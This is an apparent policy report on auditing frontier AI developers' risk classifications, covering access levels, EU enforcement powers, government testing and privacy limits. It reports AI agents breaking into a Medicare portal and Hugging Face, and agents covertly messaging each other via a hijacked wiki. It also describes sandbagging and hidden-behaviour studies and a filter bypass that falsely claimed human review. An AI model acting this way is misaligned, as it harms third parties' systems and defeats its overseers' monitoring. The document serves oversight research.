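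Outputs are more useful for checking that the tested model is the deployed one. The two can differ because outside evaluators often test an early version, as OpenAI describes, and the developer may change it before release. Suppose the deployed version would answer 2% of prompts differently from the tested one, and each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt. With 200 random prompts, the chance of seeing at least one difference is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Real models' answers vary, so a checker would need more prompts and a statistical comparison. The checker should also send the prompts from ordinary customer accounts, since a developer could give a known auditor a different version.

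To check whether a company has an undisclosed, riskier model, auditors can use compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its chips. Suppose the chips could perform 10^27 operations in a quarter, and the company's records account for 97% of that. The remaining 3% is 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Even quite good records could therefore miss enough computation to train such a model.

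### Types of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box: the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box: the auditor can examine the weights, the activations (the values the model computes while it handles an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), and can fine-tune the model.
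- Outside-the-box: the auditor gets information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

For some claims, information about the company matters as much as access to the model. Logs record what a model did in real use, and decision records can show why a company chose a tier. Staff can say whether people followed the written procedure. For a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

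People use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count most of it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, with no view inside the model. A promise of "grey-box access" therefore commits a company to very little unless the company also lists what the auditors may do.

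### The argument against relying on outputs

As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly been given black-box access by early 2024. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. A language model accepts an almost unlimited number of inputs, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because they are unlikely to think of typing it.

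Testers with black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot declines to explain a dangerous procedure, they can't tell whether the model can't explain it, was trained to refuse, or produced an answer that a filter blocked. The difference matters a great deal if someone later steals the model or gets around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

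With white-box access, testers can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. They can fine-tune the model to look for abilities that its developer trained it to suppress. They may also find evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Testing outputs can only produce cases in which the model doesn't seem to pander. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor could find no trace in the model's activations of whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

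Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Google was partly right, because a neural network's source code shows little about what the network has learned. But the argument doesn't apply to the weights, where most of that learning is stored. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were still immature, which is a better objection.

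### What later experiments found

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of access in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five language models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two, using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than the average result of tossing a coin. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

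The activations gave better clues than the outputs, but they also caused false alarms. The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models, and it got two of the five right. Training on one correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. However, this training sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging.

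These results are more encouraging for risk classification than the team's score suggests. If testers are allowed to train a model, the developer can classify it by the higher score it reaches after further training, without knowing why the score rose. The contest involved few models and only one team of investigators, so it can't show how often such training would work on a frontier model that had learned to sandbag by itself.

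There is also good evidence that internal access doesn't guarantee better results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to generate varied prompts, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped with some of the easier cases but did worse than the best black-box tools, and one internal tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

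The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which sometimes neglected a tool or failed to separate useful evidence from noise. A more skilled investigator might have done better with the same access. The most successful tool also had the models continue raw text outside the normal chat format. Many public services don't allow this, so the "black-box" access in these tests went beyond what many customers have.

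Outputs may be enough to check much simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also examined two networks with access to their weights, and its descriptions of them were about as accurate without that access. But these models take 25 clinical variables and return one number, whereas a language model can receive any text. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test, so someone still had to verify its findings.

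Fine-tuning has shown some promise for finding hidden behaviour as well as hidden ability, but auditors can't yet rely on it. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) requires examples of the kind of behaviour an auditor is looking for, so the auditor would have to suspect a behaviour before finding it this way. The method's error rates are also unknown.

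### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so a reader needs to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels for this purpose. Auditors at each level also have the access granted at the levels below.

| Assurance | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
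| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; sample logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
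| High | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

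At limited assurance, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. At moderate assurance, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. Suppose a company ran 100 tests and misreported five. If auditors repeat 20 chosen at random, they have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. That is a good chance of catching careless or selective reporting, but it drops to zero if the company leaves those five off the list the auditors choose from.

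In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought limited assurance was already achievable and moderate assurance would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. They considered high assurance possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027 if large investments started soon, but they were unsure of both dates. They recommended limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

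Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Auditors need this kind of access to judge the risk from models that the public can't use, although an auditor looking for deception would also have to confirm that no stronger model existed. For its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. People from METR also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

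OpenAI's embedded assessors should be able to check more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. However, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), access under the programme appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

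These projects have several elements of moderate assurance, such as interviews, internal documents and months of work. But most cover a single report, monitoring system or set of questions, and moderate assurance also requires a broader look at the company's practices.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An audit can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still leave readers with a false idea of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

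An auditor might examine only the best-known model. A frontier developer also has research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. A clean report on the public model does not cover these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since testing a model after development cannot prevent an accident during it.

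Settings can also change after the test. A company might give the same model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Boeing made a comparable mistake in 2016 when it changed MCAS without a new failure analysis. An audit report can reduce this problem by stating which settings its conclusions assume and when those conclusions expire, but somebody then has to monitor the settings.

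An auditor has to attack the complete system, because parts that work well separately may work badly together. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks, and the model by itself refuses 90%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, 10% get through. Testing the filter and the model separately would give the same results in either case.

A company may also protect its public service carefully while leaving the weights or the training systems exposed. Someone who steals the weights can bypass the safeguards on the public service.

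Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess whole companies. This would help, but it would make the job much larger, and an auditor with a fixed budget would have to examine each model less closely. For a question about a single classification, a narrow audit can still be sensible if the auditors clearly report what they didn't examine.

### The case against maximum access

The most serious drawback of deep access is that it creates more ways for a dangerous model to leak. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because people have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. Test transcripts may contain hazardous information about pathogens or describe weaknesses in safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

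Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that held secrets from several frontier developers would be an attractive target, and its staff might unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another.

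Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at limited assurance and $1 million or more at moderate assurance. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers can afford this, since $5 million is 1% of the revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. Time is probably the greater obstacle. A developer needs staff to support the auditors and may have to delay a release. If it keeps improving the model during the audit, the results may describe an outdated version.

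Developers can reduce the security risks without refusing access. They can let auditors run analyses on the model through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. They can also have auditors work on site, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and divide sensitive material among different people. Casper and colleagues say that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. But they admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both fully secure and flexible enough for thorough auditing, since some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

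Extra access also helps only if auditors can use it. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with only a few days get little value from a large set of documents. Sometimes the documents don't exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI developers often regard record-keeping as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. Even with full access, auditors can't learn why a company chose a threshold if nobody wrote down the reason and the people involved have forgotten it or left.

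### Matching access to the stakes

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. Black-box access with basic information would suit minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk. Grey-box access with more detailed information would suit models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. White-box access with full internal reports would suit the largest advances, when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

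Even the lowest of these levels gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. It includes the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, the ability to switch filters off, and at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the code. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could already provide the grey-box level without significant security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model.

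An invented example shows when deeper access is worth having. Take the earlier case in which the higher tier is worth its cost whenever the chance that a model belongs there is above 2%. Suppose that an output-only test misses half of the models that belong in the higher tier, while a test with deeper access misses 5%. Each test also wrongly flags 5% of the models that belong in the lower tier. If p is the chance before testing that the model belongs in the higher tier, and m is the share of such models that the test misses, then the chance that remains after a reassuring result is

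p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × 0.95).

If p is 3%, a reassuring result from an output-only test lowers it to 1.6%, which is enough to justify the lower tier. If p is 20%, the same result lowers it only to 11.6%, so the model should still go in the higher tier. A reassuring result from the deeper test would lower p from 20% to 1.3%. With these numbers, an output-only test can justify the lower tier only if p starts below about 4%, while the deeper test can do so up to about 28%. Deeper access is therefore most useful for models that may well be near or above a threshold. For a model that is clearly far below it, deeper access would add security risk and delay for little benefit.

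But somebody has to estimate p before the audit. If access depends on the developer's view that a model is a minor update or poses little risk, a developer that underestimates the risk also gets a weaker check on its estimate. A regulator could avoid this by tying access to facts that are harder to dispute, such as the amount of training compute, although that measure is imperfect.

A regulator could also choose some low-tier models at random for a deep check. If it chose one in five, and each check caught 95% of wrong classifications, a developer that had misclassified five models would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. If a developer refuses access, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, unless the developer has a good reason.

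## What do governments get to see?

The European Commission can legally demand almost everything an auditor would need to check a classification, but by early December 2026 it was known only to have sent companies questions. The British and American governments have tested frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. Officials in all three places see more of a developer's finished models than of its training data, its internal models or accidents during its research.

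### What the European Commission can demand

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this power as a sequence in which the Commission can ask for information, then evaluate the model, then require the company to act.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a further request if the developer doesn't reply, and ignoring that one can also lead to a fine.

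*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when this information is not enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the developer's consent.

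The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that officials can require, including the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what they do, which keeps the test questions secret.

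The Commission can now demand white-box access to closed models, which goes well beyond existing practice. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could argue that officials don't need the weights to answer a particular question.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* (European Commission edition) also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

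### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

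OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both had already sent documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the AI Office judged these insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

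On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore apparently not yet forced either company to give officials access to a model.

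Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over the largest platforms in 2023. It later opened proceedings against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. It employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the systemic-risk category contained 30 models, the unit would have little more than one person per model. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

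Governments can save staff time by trusting some companies more than others. In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to companies that have signed its code of practice and warns the rest to expect more requests and more detailed questions. This is practical, but a company's signature is poor evidence that it has classified a particular model correctly.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

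The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement set no minimum period for testing.

Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared them with earlier models. They also tested Sonnet's built-in safeguards and got past them in most cases. The institutes published a report on each model, but neither report put the model in a risk tier. The report on o1 warned that the testers had limited time and resources.

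The British institute has often published results without naming the models. In May 2024, for example, it reported on five models under colour names. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Anonymous results let an institute describe general trends without helping attackers or embarrassing a developer that cooperates, but outsiders can't use them to check a named company's classification.

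By 2025 the institutes had better access. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitor. Anthropic provided versions of its system with different levels of protection and the scores its filters gave each exchange.

The two companies described several resulting repairs in September 2025. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The British institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological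 misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response.

Government testers got past Anthropic's filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed a request, which Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

These results show that a government can improve a frontier product without the power to compel anyone. But the companies reported the results themselves, after making the fixes, and had an interest in showing that cooperation works. The fixes were also to safeguards, so they are not evidence that an institute has ever persuaded a developer to raise a model's capability tier.

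### Which models officials can examine

Under these agreements, officials usually get a version of a model close to the one the public will use. They send it prompts through an interface, sometimes with safeguards reduced or switched off. They don't usually receive the weights, and they can't test a model that the developer hasn't told them about.

Models with openly published weights are an exception, because anyone can download them. CAISI used published weights to evaluate several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Officials can run any test they like on such models, but only after the weights are public.

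Before August 2026, the EU also depended on what companies offered. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that such access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers took effect.

Those powers may not reach models that a company uses only for research. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Duties to report incidents apply to providers of models already on the market, so it is unclear whether those duties cover an accident with an unreleased model. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers have disputed this. The Commission may have to settle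 the question if it opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

California receives developers' own summaries of the risks from their internal models. A government therefore mostly relies on a developer's word that it is not using a more dangerous model internally, and that customers now have the version officials tested.

### What officials learn about training data

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should increase transparency and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The summary was not designed for checking whether a model is dangerous.

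Companies give approximate figures in the official template. For text, one of the ranges they can choose runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of the exact size, composition and origin of the data. These details would matter for a risk classification too. For instance, a summary can list scientific papers as a source without showing whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more infectious.

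Many companies have been slow to publish even this much. Before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in August and concluded that about 20 models still lacked one, which would mean roughly a third of the expected summaries were missing. The Commission has since written to developers that had not published the form.

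Officials can get more information than the public. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, but it only describes where the training data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it. The regulation on access doesn't list the training data itself, although officials could probably reach it through employee-level access if they asked.

Officials who haven't seen the training data have to trust the developer on at least two kinds of claim: that it filtered out hazardous material, and that the model had not already seen the test questions. For example, OpenAI's second set of browser flaws for testing Astra is a fair test only if OpenAI is right about when the training data ended.

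### What the documents leave out

Officials' strongest routine rights are to documentation. The AI Act requires developers to record a model's architecture, its number of parameters and the computing power used to train it. For a model with systemic risk, they must also describe their evaluations and the results. Companies that have signed the code of practice send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model.

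Officials can see from these papers which tier a company chose and the reasons it gives. They are less likely to see tests the company ran but left out, discussion of a disputed result, or earlier drafts of a threshold. Boeing's revealing emails and minutes, for instance, would not have been in a certification file.

The Commission can ask for such records under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance, but it may not know that they exist. A request for "all evaluation results" will not uncover a test that the company has classed as an experiment. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has separate channels for whistleblowers and complaints. An employee could use the whistleblower channel to tell officials which document to ask for.

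The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, argue in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. These claims are a sensible place to start because officials can check them against records. It is much harder to verify a company's judgement that the results place a model just below a threshold.

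### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards that the company usually builds into its public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the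 agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
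| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The complaint is fair, since OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, but that period was less than a third of the total delay. For up to 54 days before that, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the staff who checked it needed time to confirm the fault and alert their superiors.

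A reporting deadline would therefore have helped only partly. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California does for critical safety incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 15 August. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days unless it also made developers watch their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happened.

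The delay also overlapped with a major classification. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, its record of the Medicare breach was at least three weeks old, and Services Australia had heard nothing about it. The breach might not have changed Astra's tier, which was already the highest. But anyone in the Australian government judging the risk from OpenAI's agents at that time lacked important evidence involving one of the government's own systems.

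Other governments and victims have had similar trouble. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", according to 高.

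In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Without the filing date, the public can't tell whether OpenAI complied with that requirement.

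### Why officials tend to find known risks

The joint tests of Sonnet and o1 covered biology, hacking and software development, which were already on the developers' own lists of risks. This overlap is reasonable because these are serious dangers, tests for them exist, and governments have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. But if officials and developers test for the same risks, a reassuring government test result is weak evidence that the developer's list is complete.

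The Medicare breach would have been hard to find with such tests, because the agent broke into a server during an ordinary research task, when it couldn't get the data it was looking for. A government that had measured the model's hacking ability might have learned that the model could break into a server, but not that it would do so while researching medical spending. OpenAI learned this from its own agents' records, which outside officials don't normally see.

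Those records may be more useful for finding unfamiliar risks than another week with the finished model. A government could ask developers for a sample of cases in which an agent tried to get around a restriction, including harmless ones. It would then see some dangers before they caused an accident, including some in models not yet released.

Officials can also widen their questions after an incident, as the EU has done. The European Commission's AI scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's November questions also covered monitoring. Wider questions are useful, but officials studied the risk of agents escaping their test environments months after some had escaped.

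### The case against giving governments more

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some material, because their methods are valuable to competitors and an official or outside expert could leak them. To reduce this risk, the EU binds its experts to confidentiality, considers their security arrangements before appointing them, and bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets except under strict conditions. These rules largely meet the objection that showing something to a regulator means showing it to rivals. However, they also limit what the public can learn, because the Commission may know that a classification is weak and be unable to publish the evidence.

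Security is a stronger objection, because thieves could target a copy of the weights held in a government office. But officials rarely need a copy, since the EU's regulation lets the Commission request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. Sharing documents and incident reports is less risky than sharing weights.

Mandatory access is of little use to an agency without enough skilled staff. The Commission could hire outside experts, but it must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months or more. Few people can test frontier models, and developers already employ many of them, so the Commission may struggle to find experts who are both qualified and independent.

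A government that can enter a company's systems and delay a product could use that power to punish a critic or influence what a model says, a danger that deserves more attention than it usually gets. China's pre-launch review already covers political content. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek measured both security and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Testing a foreign product for such narratives is reasonable, but a similar test of a domestic company's model could easily become political supervision.

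The EU has some protections against abuse of this access. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and a company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The power to switch off logging is more troubling, because it may leave the company without its own record of what officials did. An independent body could keep a sealed log, which a court could open if the company alleged abuse.

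These objections apply more strongly to permanent access to weights than to compulsory reporting. A rule requiring developers to report every known case of an agent entering an outside system without permission, including during research, would not reveal how to build a model. The rule would have to define reportable cases narrowly, because a company that reviews billions of runs could otherwise overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It would also require a government office that checks for new reports every day.

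Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed going further in the United States, by making testing compulsory before the most advanced systems are released. This would stop a developer from withholding a finished model from testers, but it could delay useful products and would come too late to prevent accidents during development. In Europe, the Commission already has the right to inspect models, and the immediate problem is finding out whether 40 people can do the work. It could begin by using the access its regulation allows to inspect one model whose classification is close to a threshold.

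## How do privacy and confidentiality limit outside researchers?

An outside researcher who wants to check a developer's classification usually has no right to inspect the model or its data, and sees only what the developer agrees to show. Developers often cite privacy or confidentiality when they refuse. Data protection law imposes duties on them, but it rarely forbids an audit outright, and most other refusals are the developer's own choice. Researchers can also get answers from data without seeing it, though few have tried this with frontier models, mainly because nobody can make a developer take part.

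### Four separate barriers

Training sets contain personal data because developers collect text from the web, where people have posted names, addresses and accounts of their illnesses. Logs of users' conversations contain even more. In the EU, a developer needs a legal ground before it can show such data to anyone, including outside researchers.

Trade secrets are facts that have commercial value because they are secret, such as a training method or a model's weights. The law lets the owner sue someone who steals or leaks a secret, but it doesn't stop the owner from showing it to a researcher, and the owner keeps the protection if the researcher is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Keeping a trade secret from researchers is therefore the developer's choice, unless the developer has promised confidentiality to somebody else, such as a publisher that licensed its archive.

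Some material is hazardous no matter who owns it. If a model explains how to make a virus more infectious, a transcript of its answer is dangerous too. Export controls and nuclear secrecy laws cover part of this material, but for most results in biology and hacking, the developer decides what is too dangerous to share, and it often has good reason to be careful.

The last barrier is contractual. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. Researchers who want more than an ordinary account usually have to sign a separate agreement. Brundage and colleagues say that the public can rarely see the terms of these agreements, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the research. Developers also choose whom to admit. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*,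 the company reviews applications once a month and receives thousands.

One request can run into four barriers at once. Suppose a researcher asks to see the documents about pathogens that a developer removed from its training data. Some of the documents contain their authors' email addresses, the filter that found the documents is a trade secret, the contents are hazardous, and the developer wants a veto over publication. The developer can delete the addresses, protect the filter with a confidentiality agreement, and let a biosecurity specialist read the documents on site. It could still reasonably check a draft for hazardous details, but a general veto would mostly protect its reputation.

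### What data protection law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require a researcher to get consent from everyone in a dataset. A public university can often rely on its public task, and other researchers can rely on a "legitimate interest" if people's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if there are safeguards. Sensitive data, such as health records, need an additional legal ground. Researchers must use no more personal data than their question requires. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous results, such as most tables of totals.

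The regulation has no special permission for audits. A developer can hire an auditor as a "processor", which simplifies the legal position but limits the auditor's independence, because a processor may handle personal data only on the developer's instructions. An auditor that chooses its own questions will normally need its own legal ground for handling the data.

Privacy duties can also produce useful evidence. When a very large online platform identifies systemic risks in its service, it will probably have to write a data protection impact assessment, according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities. This assessment describes what data the company uses, what could go wrong and how the company limits the danger.

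Companies sometimes apply a stricter privacy standard to researchers than to themselves. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS said that online platforms had argued their data were too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling the same data to customers. AI developers do something similar when they train models on personal data and then cite privacy to deny auditors access to it.

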